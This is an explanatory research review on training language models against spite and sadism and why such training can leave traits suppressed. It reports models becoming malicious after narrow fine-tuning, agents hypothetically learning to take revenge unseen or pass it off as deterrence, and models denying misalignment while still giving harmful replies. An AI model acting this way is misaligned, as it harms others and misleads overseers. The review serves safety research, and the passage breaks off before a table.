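# How training AI systems against spite and sadism can backfire

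## Spite, sadism and the training meant to reduce them

Spite and sadism are motives for harming others as an end in itself. Psychologists and economists have studied both in people, and some AI safety researchers now ask whether AI systems could acquire them in training and whether developers could prevent it. Much of this work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an organisation that tries to reduce the risk of powerful AI causing suffering on an enormous scale. Training a system against these motives can backfire, because they may persist unnoticed or the system may lose abilities that people want it to have.

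### Motives that look alike

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences. Such an agent seeks the frustration for its own sake. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference, at least in some contexts, for there to be more suffering. This definition doesn't require pleasure, so it includes someone who believes that an offender deserves to suffer and finds it fair when this happens, but doesn't enjoy it.

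Suppose an AI agent trades goods for a company, and a rival agent steals some of its stock. The first agent then destroys the rival's goods, at some loss to itself. It may do this to deter further theft, out of vengeance, or because it values the rival's loss whatever the rival has done. The act is the same in each case, but the motives would lead to different behavior in other circumstances. If nobody could learn who destroyed the goods, and the two agents would never meet again, an agent that wanted only deterrence would leave the goods alone. A vengeful agent would still destroy them, but not if the rival had never stolen. An agent that values others' losses in general would destroy the goods in both situations.

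Macé and colleagues count the last two agents as spiteful, but not the one that aims to deter. A sadistic agent, by contrast, cares about what the victim feels. It would lose interest if it learned that the rival was software that feels nothing, whereas a purely spiteful agent would still want to thwart the rival's goal. In people, the two motives often occur together. Buhler gives the example of a person who conspicuously eats meat because it upsets a vegetarian. "Malevolence" is an umbrella term for spite, sadism and related dispositions.

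Much behaviour that looks malevolent has other motives. Buhler points out that a bullfighting crowd may simply lack empathy for the bull and enjoy an impressive spectacle. Punishment raises a practical difficulty, because people want AI systems to deter cheating. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for experiments at CLR, therefore separates "punitiveness", a tendency to punish wrongdoers out of proportion, from ordinary norm enforcement and deterrence. Asking an agent for its reasons may not reveal its motives. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review of revenge research by Jackson and colleagues, which reports that people give deterrence as their reason when asked to justify revenge, yet also take revenge in economic games on partners they know they will never meet again.

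### Four routes to a spiteful system

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce spite. All four are hypotheses that draw heavily on theories of how spite evolved in humans.

Spite can serve as a commitment device. An agent's threat to destroy a thief's goods is hard to believe if carrying it out would only add to the agent's losses. If rivals know that the agent would welcome the chance, they steal less and concede more, and a training process that rewards good results will favour the spiteful agent. This works only if rivals can see the preference. In the economic models that Macé and colleagues cite, selection does not favour such preferences when other players cannot observe them.

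Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward, even if it influences no one. Suppose that destroying the goods makes the agent lose 1 point and its rival lose 3. The agent should not do this if training scores it on its own points, but if developers keep whichever agent finishes ahead, destroying the goods widens its lead by 2. Morgan and Steiglitz worked out an evolutionary version of this in 2003. The standard model rules out spite because strategies spread according to their own payoffs, but in their model growth depends on the difference between a player's payoff and its opponent's. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) gives a general form of their model, in which a player's effective payoff is its own payoff minus β times the opponent's, with β running from 0 (no spite) to 1. In the example, destroying the goods changes the agent's effective payoff by −1 + 3β, which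 is positive when β exceeds one third.

A third possibility is imitation. Language models learn from human writing and human judgements, and people often retaliate even when it does them no good. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much the other side's gains come at their own expense. Macé and colleagues note that vengefulness is ubiquitous in humans while unconditional spite is rare, which suggests that imitation would more readily produce a vengeful agent than one that harms everybody.

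The last route is faulty generalisation, where a system learns behaviour that suits training but becomes spiteful elsewhere. For example, trading agents might learn to be honest during training because each would respond to a single theft by destroying everything the thief owns, for ever. Since nobody steals, no agent carries out the threat and its harshness goes uncorrected in training, but the first theft after release would trigger it.

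Some experimental evidence suggests that rewards in games can affect a model's general dispositions. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a language model for its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray, and then behaved more selfishly in unrelated tests such as dividing money. Selfishness differs from spite, however, because a selfish agent would give up nothing of its own to see a rival's goods destroyed.

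### Why CLR singles out spite

Taylor in effect accepts that developers need not address spite separately if they achieve alignment, meaning a system that does what its operators intend. A fully aligned system would want to lose its spite if its operator disapproved of it, and an operator who approved of the spite would be reluctant to apply the remedy. Work on spite therefore matters mostly where alignment fails.

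Training against spite and sadism is meant to make misalignment less terrible if it occurs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* states a preference for misaligned AIs that are indifferent to people over ones that are actively malicious. Spite also makes an agent willing to risk conflicts that an indifferent agent would settle, because mutual destruction seems less bad when the other side loses too, and victory seems more rewarding. Agents generally try to preserve their preferences, so an early influence on those preferences might last.

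The central question is whether developers could shape one preference in a system whose other goals they had failed to control, and Macé and colleagues say they are unsure. Motives formed early in training may persist and become the final goal, in which case developers would have to predict which motives a training process produces and how they will combine. Alternatively, early motives may disappear, so that the final goal depends only on the training objective and the kinds of solution that neural networks tend to find. An objective that rewards spite less could then help, unless training favours systems that only pretend to share that objective. Macé and colleagues considered several factors, including the risk that rivals might drive harder bargains with an AI they believed to be free of spite, and on balance thought reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

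### How a language model comes to have a character

Most current AI assistants run on large language models, which developers train in two main phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next across a vast body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story about Linda, who asks her ex-colleague David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model must represent what each of them believes and wants. Pretraining text also contains sadists, and a model must represent them to predict that text well.

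Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting it towards replies they prefer. They may give the model sample replies to copy, pairs of better and worse replies (preference training), and rewards for successful answers (reinforcement learning). Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

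A persona is a set of correlated traits that an AI model can enact as a character. According to the persona selection model, AI models learn many personas in pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A training example therefore teaches more than its literal content. To predict an example's effect, Marks and colleagues propose asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character.

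This explains emergent misalignment, a finding that surprised researchers. Models they fine-tuned to slip security flaws into code also expressed a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. A programmer who sabotages a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the model generalises from sabotage to malice. When the training prompts openly ask for flawed code, the broad effect disappears, presumably because the model is then just following instructions.

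Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-3, an open model, write as an evil character and as a harmless one, then subtracted the average internal activity for the harmless character from that for the evil one. Adding the resulting pattern to the model's activity as it writes makes its text more evil. They could extract such a pattern within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and patterns from early pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. Of the post-training stages, preference training weakened the effect most. The study shows that a researcher can still bring out the evil character by adding the right internal pattern, but not that the assistant would turn evil unprompted.

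The persona account may be incomplete. Marks and colleagues do not know whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant character. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, a longer essay from CLR, concedes that heavy optimisation might instil some propensities regardless of persona because they are useful for almost any goal. The persona account explains spite learned by imitation well, but if an agent becomes spiteful because spite helps it win games, its spite may have little to do with any character in its pretraining text.

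### What developers can change, and how it can backfire

Anti-malevolence training covers any change to a system's data, rewards or fine-tuning that aims to make it less spiteful or sadistic. The main options are these:

- Developers can penalise spiteful outputs, including ones they provoke deliberately by searching for situations that bring out conflict.
- In preference training, they can pair a spiteful response with a better one and train the model towards the better one.
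- They can filter cruel or vengeful material out of the training data, or instruct the people who supply demonstrations not to model needless retaliation. Adding stories about well-behaved AI is a related idea.
- Where agents train against one another, developers can select them on absolute rather than relative scores, reward them for benefiting others, or replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills.

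The last two try to remove a cause of spite. Penalties and preference training usually act on the system's visible behavior. This is a problem because the deterring agent and the vengeful agent destroy the same goods and would receive the same penalty.

An intervention backfires if it leaves things worse than they would have been without it. Training that removes only half of a system's spite may be disappointing, but it has not backfired by this definition.

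Sometimes the trait survives the training. The trading agent passes every test, then destroys a rival's goods after later fine-tuning or in a situation the tests didn't cover. The agent would have been just as spiteful without the training, so up to this point the training has only failed. It backfires when people trust the agent because of it and give the agent more power or drop other safeguards.

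The training may also strengthen the trait or hide it. An agent that loses points whenever an overseer sees it take revenge could learn to take revenge unseen, or to describe it as deterrence. Marks and colleagues similarly worry that if an assistant is trained to deny having moral status, the model might infer that the Assistant believes otherwise and is lying. CLR warns that naive alignment training could make misalignment "more sneaky".

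Finally, the training may remove something useful along with the malice. The agent might stop punishing thieves altogether, fail to foresee what a malicious rival will do, or refuse to help a novelist write an arson scene. These losses can occur even if the training removes every trace of spite, and developers must then weigh them against the harm prevented.

### How much direct evidence there is

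Very few experiments deal with spite itself. Taylor's agenda listed some as under way but gave no results. One involved fine-tuning a model to act spitefully in simple games and checking whether the behaviour spreads.

The closest work to a direct measurement of spite is *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), in which eight language models, since superseded, divided points between themselves and a peer. In one version, a model could gain 5 points and give the peer 7, gain 4 and give 1, gain 2 and take 2 from the peer, or lose 1 and take 6 from the peer. Llama-4-Maverick moved towards the options that hurt the peer, even when this lowered its own score, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B stayed cooperative. In another version, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce the score of a peer that had just played aggressively. These choices look spiteful, but the prompts presented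 the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so a model playing only to win might have made the same choices. The researchers did not try to train the behaviour away.

Most other evidence concerns neighbouring traits. Experiments on "evil" personas come fairly close to sadism, because the definition of "evil" in *Steering at the Source* (2026) includes taking satisfaction in human pain. It also includes deception, manipulation and hatred of humanity, so a result about "evil" may not hold for sadism alone. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), Lulla, Collins and colleagues studied narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In 318 people, they identified pleasure at others' pain as a central link between the three traits. This connects the traits to sadism, though Buhler's definition excludes their non-sadistic forms. The researchers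 then fine-tuned language models on psychological questionnaires, and as few as 36 items shifted the models' behaviour well beyond the questions themselves.

A small amount of training can also reverse misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) traced emergent misalignment largely to an internal "toxic persona" feature, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour.

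## Why the trait can survive training and return after fine-tuning

Training against malevolence can make spiteful acts rare without removing whatever in the model produces them. A trait has been removed only if no small change to the model could bring it back. A suppressed trait is unlikely to appear in the conditions developers have tested, but it could return when developers or their customers fine-tune the model after its safety training, as they often do.

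### Why the training signal fades

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, shows how training can stop short of removing the trait. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the trading agent, a prompt might describe a theft. The preferred reply might be to claim compensation, and the rejected reply to destroy everything the thief owns.

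DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. It gives each reply an implicit reward:

r(reply) = β × log(probability under the current model ÷ probability under the frozen copy)

The reward is positive for replies that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model to the frozen copy. For each pair, training moves the model's parameters in this direction:

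β × σ(r(rejected) − r(preferred)) × [∇ log p(preferred) − ∇ log p(rejected)]

The bracket raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight before it, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), sets how much this pair of replies changes the model.

At the start both rewards are 0, so the weight is 0.5. Once the preferred reply's reward exceeds the rejected reply's by 2, the weight is about 0.12, and at a margin of 5 it is about 0.007. If β is 1, a margin of 5 means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one by e^5, or about 148. A smaller β requires a larger shift for the same margin. By then the vengeful reply has become improbable, and the model has almost stopped learning from the pair.

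Developers cannot simply keep the push at full strength, because removing the weight can make the model degenerate, as Rafailov and colleagues found.

The formula also depends only on how likely the model is to write each reply, so any internal change that makes the vengeful reply unlikely is enough. Training could remove whatever produces the vengeance, or it could only stop these prompts from triggering it. The pull towards the frozen copy favours small changes. In the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues derive, the trained model is the frozen copy with each reply's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. If rewards are finite, any reply the frozen copy could write keeps a probability above zero.

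Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because a developer can penalise only what the model does. Once the agent has stopped taking revenge in training, it receives no further penalties that might weaken the motive, so little pressure remains to remove it. This doesn't prove that the motive survives. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model or train it further.

### What researchers found inside trained models

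Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to look inside a model in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used GPT-2-medium, a small model that was already old. Each of its many thousands of neurons, when active, adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal state. The researchers looked for neurons whose patterns push the model towards insults and obscenities, then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and harmless text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic output, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

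The toxic neurons had hardly changed. Almost every parameter in the model had stayed nearly the same, but many tiny changes together shifted the model's internal state so that those neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues then multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made them easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model's general fluency did not decline. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

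*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) also found that DPO barely moved the weights, in GPT-2-medium and three newer models. However, setting only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels reproduced just 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, adjusting 256 toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.241. Most of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. Roughly half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, but overall toxicity fell. This makes toxicity look harder to remove, since there may be no small group of neurons for developers to cut out.

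Both studies measured offensive language, so a politely worded plan to ruin a rival would score low. Their results are therefore better evidence about how preference training works than about cruelty.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, had already found something similar in toy models. In one experiment, they taught a model to count the a's in a string and then fine-tuned it to count the b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could still count the a's and add one. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the original behaviour. They called such a thin addition a "wrapper". Lee and colleagues instead found changes spread through the network, and they suggest that DPO's pull towards the original model may explain the difference.

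Jain and colleagues also tested small models that write simple stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again and measured how quickly they relearned. Before the retraining, one fine-tuned model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, as did a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 300 steps it was 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Since both models started at the same rate, the fine-tuned model's faster learning suggests that it had kept some of its old ability.

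Research on larger models has mostly concerned refusals of harmful requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects evidence that ordinary safety training is shallow. As few as 10 adversarial examples can undo it, and it mainly affects the first few words of a reply. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, supports the more cautious claim that some forms of post-training alter refusals more readily than underlying knowledge in the models studied. It does not support the claim that post-training changes only style.

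Depth also depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the advantage lasted well into the reply. This result still measures only suppression, so it doesn't show how much additional fine-tuning the improvement would withstand.

### How narrow training brings out a malicious persona

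Emergent misalignment is closer to cruelty than offensive language is. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so their measure covers ordinary lawbreaking as well as cruelty. For example, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

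Researchers found the "toxic persona" feature with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the model with each one, adding it to or subtracting it from the model's activity. The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

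Emergent misalignment doesn't require a trait that safety training had suppressed. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. After the same fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This fits the persona account better than the idea that bad training data simply removes safety training and reveals an existing trait. Safety training may still offer some protection, because in experiments with reinforcement learning, versions of o3-mini without it became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

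Wang and colleagues tried to reverse the misalignment of a GPT-4o model that they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, though, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels even after longer training. The model trained on health advice also kept writing more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that training in an unrelated domain may mainly suppress the broad misalignment, while training in the original domain does more to reverse its cause.

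Some of the reported speed of recovery may be an artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported that models recovered almost at once, but attributed this largely to the lengths of the responses in the training data. After correcting for length, the researchers could still misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made these models give misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time. The researchers then steered models fine-tuned only on good advice. Adding one feature to Gemma 3 27B raised its rate of misaligned replies to 62%, compared with 35% for its worst fine-tuned version. The steered model proposed cruel plans in cynical language,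 although it sometimes added that they were hypothetical.

Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B cut their misalignment rate to about 1%. Randomly chosen features almost never produced coherent misalignment, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. But only about a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as promising could induce misalignment, and the strongest ones for inducing it in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably suppress it. Another language model graded misalignment on replies to just eight questions, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

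The same study gives some idea of where these features come from. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text that activated the features most strongly, and found many stories about villains and domination. They couldn't check whether the models had been trained on those documents. Fine-tuning on the human-written text itself did not produce coherent misalignment. But when another model rewrote it as questions and answers, fine-tuning on these made up to 10% of Gemma 3's replies misaligned, compared with 4% for questions and answers based on random documents.

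One interpretation from Vetter and colleagues is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. If they are right, anti-malevolence training could detach a cruel persona from the assistant but leave the model just as able to portray it, and later data could reattach it. This is one reason for interest in filtering pretraining data, but it also means that a persona's presence in the model is a poor guide to how the assistant will normally behave.

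Misalignment can also return when the features linked to it are blocked. In experiments for *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on bad data while preventing it from increasing its use of those features. This worked well for a single pass through the data, but misalignment came back with longer training, apparently because the model learned to produce the same behaviour in another way.

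Fine-tuning on flawed data does not always produce malice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of performance on the intended task. Vetter and colleagues, by contrast, found misalignment in all four of their models, which were much smaller than the two affected models in the first study. Differences in training data or in the criterion for misalignment may explain the discrepancy.

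### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning only on harmless data doesn't always avoid these problems. Ordinary harmless data seems fairly safe, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found a kind that isn't. They rewrote innocuous instructions so that a safety-trained model would be more likely to refuse them, then paired each one with its original, harmless answer. An automated check flagged none of the resulting examples as harmful.

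Fine-tuning on these examples taught the models to answer where they would previously have refused, and the change carried over to harmful requests. A judge model scored replies to harmful prompts from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help. On one standard set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.13 after fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data, 2.82 on the rewritten data, and 4.64 on openly harmful data. The order was the same for two other models.

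They also tested when the change carries over by inserting four alarming keywords into each harmless instruction. The model initially refused 94% of the instructions when the keywords were at the end and 91% when they were scattered through the text. After fine-tuning on harmless answers, the model trained with keywords at the end still refused 95% of harmful requests, while the one trained with scattered keywords refused only 31%. This is probably because a model can learn to ignore keywords in a fixed place, whereas scattered keywords force a more general change in when it refuses. The experiment used one training run per condition, so only large differences like this one are reliable.

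In a further test, the researchers wrote four versions of the same 100 examples, keeping the answers identical but making the instructions increasingly likely to provoke a refusal. The harmfulness score after fine-tuning rose from 1.07 with the mildest version to 2.03 with the strongest. Harmfulness therefore depended on how strongly the training went against the model's existing caution, as well as on whether the data looked harmful.

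These results measure harmful compliance. A model that helps a user write malware has done what the user asked, and may have no preference for anyone's suffering. Refusal training and anti-malevolence training could therefore fail in different ways.

Still, the finding suggests a risk worth testing. Suppose developers trained the trading agent to avoid anything that looks like revenge. A customer then fine-tunes it to cancel contracts with suppliers who deliver late, which is legitimate but resembles retaliation. If the agent's restraint works like a refusal, it may learn to hold back less in general. Nobody in these studies tested this, and the agent could equally learn a narrow rule about late deliveries.

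### How to tell removal from suppression

The speed of relearning is informative only when compared with a suitable control. Lulla and colleagues showed in questionnaire experiments that language models pick up antisocial traits quickly. The effects were not very specific, since the models trained towards psychopathy or narcissism scored highest on Machiavellianism. If an agent becomes spiteful after a few dozen examples, this may just mean that spite is easy to learn.

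Suppose an agent became spiteful while training against other agents, and developers then trained it not to be. To test whether any of the trait survived, they could take a copy saved before the agent trained against others and fine-tune both on the same small set of spiteful examples. If the retrained agent became spiteful sooner than the copy, some of the trait would have survived. If both learned at the same rate, the corrective training would have returned the agent roughly to where it started, at least by this measure. This comparison is much harder when a model learned spite from pretraining text, because developers would need a separate pretraining run without such text to produce the control.

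Tests of behaviour in new situations would need to include provocation, because an evaluation without thefts would miss the trading agent's vengefulness. The encounters would also need to be untraceable and one-off, to rule out deterrence as the motive, and revenge would need to leave the agent worse off, to rule out selfishness.

Evaluators need more than one reply per question to judge how harmful a model is. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of flawed data. Every resulting model looked more harmful when judged by the worst of ten replies than by a single one. Evaluators also need to read each reply to the end. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, examined a model after harmful fine-tuning and found 32 requests where the model was at least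 90% likely to open with a refusal. In 22 of these cases, it went on to produce harmful content.

Asking the model about itself is even less useful. Weckauff and colleagues asked their models whether they were better described as an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose "misaligned" at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, or on flawed legal or security advice, never did, yet for 65% to 97% of the test questions, these models gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts. A model's denial that it is spiteful is therefore weak evidence that the spite is gone.

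A model's internal activity can show early signs of misalignment before its behavior does. Wang and colleagues found that mixing 5% bad examples into otherwise good data made the toxic persona feature more active, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. For spite, researchers could check whether related features become active when a rival provokes the agent, even if the agent then behaves well.

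But a trace may have little influence on behaviour. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each, after which the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in one test. Yet a simple classifier reading their internal activity could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. The models had kept the information that a request was harmful, but this no longer led them to refuse. Similarly, a representation of spite could survive anti-malevolence training without making the agent spiteful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings.

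Steering a feature shows whether it can change behaviour, but not whether it does so in normal use, since a researcher may push the feature to levels that no ordinary prompt would cause. The case that training had removed the trait would be most convincing if the agent relearned spite no faster than the control, it stayed restrained under new provocations, and the features that had previously driven its spite stayed inactive.

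### Malleability or a hidden malicious core

Small datasets can make these models better as easily as worse. If a little fine-tuning makes an assistant malicious, we can't infer from this that a malicious character was underneath it, or tell which version is the real one.

Much of the evidence supports this reply. Wang and colleagues used 6,000 examples to misalign GPT-4o and about 120 to restore it. If the model had a hidden malicious core, we would expect the opposite, though fewer than 6,000 might have been enough. Lulla and colleagues shifted antisocial traits in both directions. Models that had no safety training to strip away also became misaligned. And the ability to recognise harmful requests survived harmful fine-tuning, just as toxic neurons survived DPO, so anyone who takes those neurons as evidence of a hidden villain would also have to take that ability as evidence of a hidden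 conscience.

*Beyond Safe Data* cites a theoretical result that fine-tuning pulls an aligned model back towards its pretraining distribution. Most pretraining text isn't malicious, but vengefulness is much more common in people than unconditional spite. A model that drifted back might therefore become more ready to retaliate without wanting to harm everyone.

On balance, malleability seems to explain these experiments better than a hidden core does. This is only partly reassuring, because if a few hundred examples can reverse a trait in either direction, the developers' anti-malevolence training lasts only until somebody fine-tunes the model on the wrong data. Developers would have to repeat their tests after every round of training.

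The malleability reply also applies only to traits that need new training to return. An agent that takes revenge the first time someone steals from it, with no change to its weights, was already vengeful. Emergent misalignment experiments cannot show how common such agents are, because they test for malice after changing the weights.

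## When the trait becomes tied to a cue in the prompt

Certain words in the prompt can also bring a trait back without further training. Much of the evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted trait in the training prompts so that the model shows it less when later prompts don't ask for it.

### Asking for the trait during training

Suppose developers want the trading agent to learn bargaining from records of real negotiations, but the traders in those records often take revenge. Removing every record that contains revenge would also remove a lot of good bargaining. With inoculation prompting, the developers keep the records and add a line such as "You are a vengeful trader" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They fine-tune the agent as usual, then leave the line out when they release the agent. They hope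 the agent will keep the bargaining skill and take revenge only when told to.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues first tried this on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When each training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals.

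The method also worked against emergent misalignment. A single sentence calling the assistant malicious and evil greatly reduced it for three datasets, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already used the technique in some of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

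### Two accounts of why it works

On one account, training on an example of bad behaviour does little to change the assistant's character when the prompt asks for that behaviour, because the prompt already explains it. A trader who takes revenge is probably vengeful, unless the trader was told to do it and may only be obedient.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts this idea into a formula. For a reply y to a request x, it compares how likely the model was to give that reply before training, with and without the inoculation prompt:

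A = log p(y | x, inoculation prompt) − log p(y | x, neutral prompt)

If the training data would normally give a reply reward r, the vengeful prompt leaves r − βA for the model to learn, where β is a constant like the one in DPO. Suppose the untrained agent takes revenge 1% of the time under a neutral prompt and 50% of the time under the vengeful one, and every training example shows revenge. With β at 1, r is log(100%/1%), about 4.6, and A is log(50%/1%), about 3.9, so only about 0.7 is left to learn.

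The rival account is conditionalisation, in which the model learns the trait in full but shows it only when the prompt shares some feature with the training prompts. The formula doesn't exclude this, because it gives the size of the remaining push but doesn't determine whether the model will apply what it learns when the training prompt is absent.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. If conditionalisation is the whole explanation, an irrelevant sentence should suppress the trait as effectively as a request for the trait, because either can mark the training context. Restoring the training prompt should also make the model behave worse than an untrained model given the same prompt. If the prompt works only by explaining the behaviour away, neither effect should appear.

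### What irrelevant and rephrased prompts do

Tan and colleagues found that the meaning of the prompt mattered. On insecure code, a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention flawed code gave no protection. They also created an inoculation prompt from scratch by teaching a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish whenever the system prompt called it Bob. Calling it Bob during further training then inoculated it against Spanish. A similar attempt with capital letters worked less well.

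Riché and Warncke (2026) at CLR repeated and extended seven earlier set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and got less tidy results. Fixed prompts unrelated to the trait, such as a fact about Venus, weakened some of what the model learned in five of the set-ups. They had the opposite effect in the set-up with Spanish and capitals, and the seventh was inconclusive. Inoculation prompts themselves often weakened the wanted trait too. For example, when the training data was both French and playful, a prompt asking only for playfulness also suppressed the French. A model that ties everything it learns to a recurring sentence would behave like this.

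Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that no single wording marked the training context. Most of the French came back, and playfulness rose only slightly. In most other set-ups, however, the unwanted trait also came back, and with insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment. They still think that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method works well, but they couldn't determine its share, and they ran each condition only once.

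*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence against a purely conditional account. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" replies and found that prompts about other traits, or about nothing in particular, did not protect it. The outcome also depended on how long they trained the model, how many prompts they used and how much of the model they allowed to change. Such differences could explain the disagreement.

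### Looking inside an inoculated model

Both accounts predict good behaviour once the prompt is gone, so it is hard to tell them apart with ordinary tests. In August 2026 a researcher published a comparison of the internal activity of six versions of Qwen2.5-14B, a small model by current standards. One was the original model, and another had been trained on correct medical advice. The other four had been trained on the same bad medical advice. One of these had no training prompt, and the other three were trained with a sentence calling the assistant malicious and evil, a few neutral facts, or 2,500 paraphrases of the "evil" sentence.

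The researcher first asked all six models 41 questions unrelated to medicine, without any of the training prompts. The model trained on bad advice without a prompt gave misaligned replies 37.4% of the time. Training with the "evil" prompt cut this to 3.6%, about the same as the original model's 3.7%. Training with the neutral facts cut it to 14.3%, and training with the paraphrases cut it to 16.7%.

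The researcher subtracted the original model's average activations from the misaligned model's to get an activation direction. Removing this direction from the misaligned model reduced its share of misaligned replies from 24.9% to 3.9%. Removing a random direction reduced it only to 21.1%, so the first direction influenced the model's behaviour.

A scale along this direction runs from 0 for the misaligned model to 1 for the model trained on correct advice. Without their prompts, all three inoculated models scored above 1. With their training prompts restored, they scored between 0.50 and 0.53, about halfway back to the misaligned model. These scores already subtract the prompt's effect on a comparison model, so the prompt alone doesn't account for the drop, and much of the trait that seemed to be gone was only suppressed.

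The results for bad medical advice were similar. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched the advice in the training data, the model inoculated with the "evil" prompt scored 0.048 without the prompt and 0.787 with it. Some of this rise could come from the prompt itself, since a model told to be evil may give bad advice anyway. That doesn't explain the result for the model trained with neutral facts, whose score rose from 0.473 to 0.772.

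### Why the "evil" prompt did not uncover hidden malice

The researcher also restored the prompts for eight general questions and, as a control, gave the same prompts to the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned replies.

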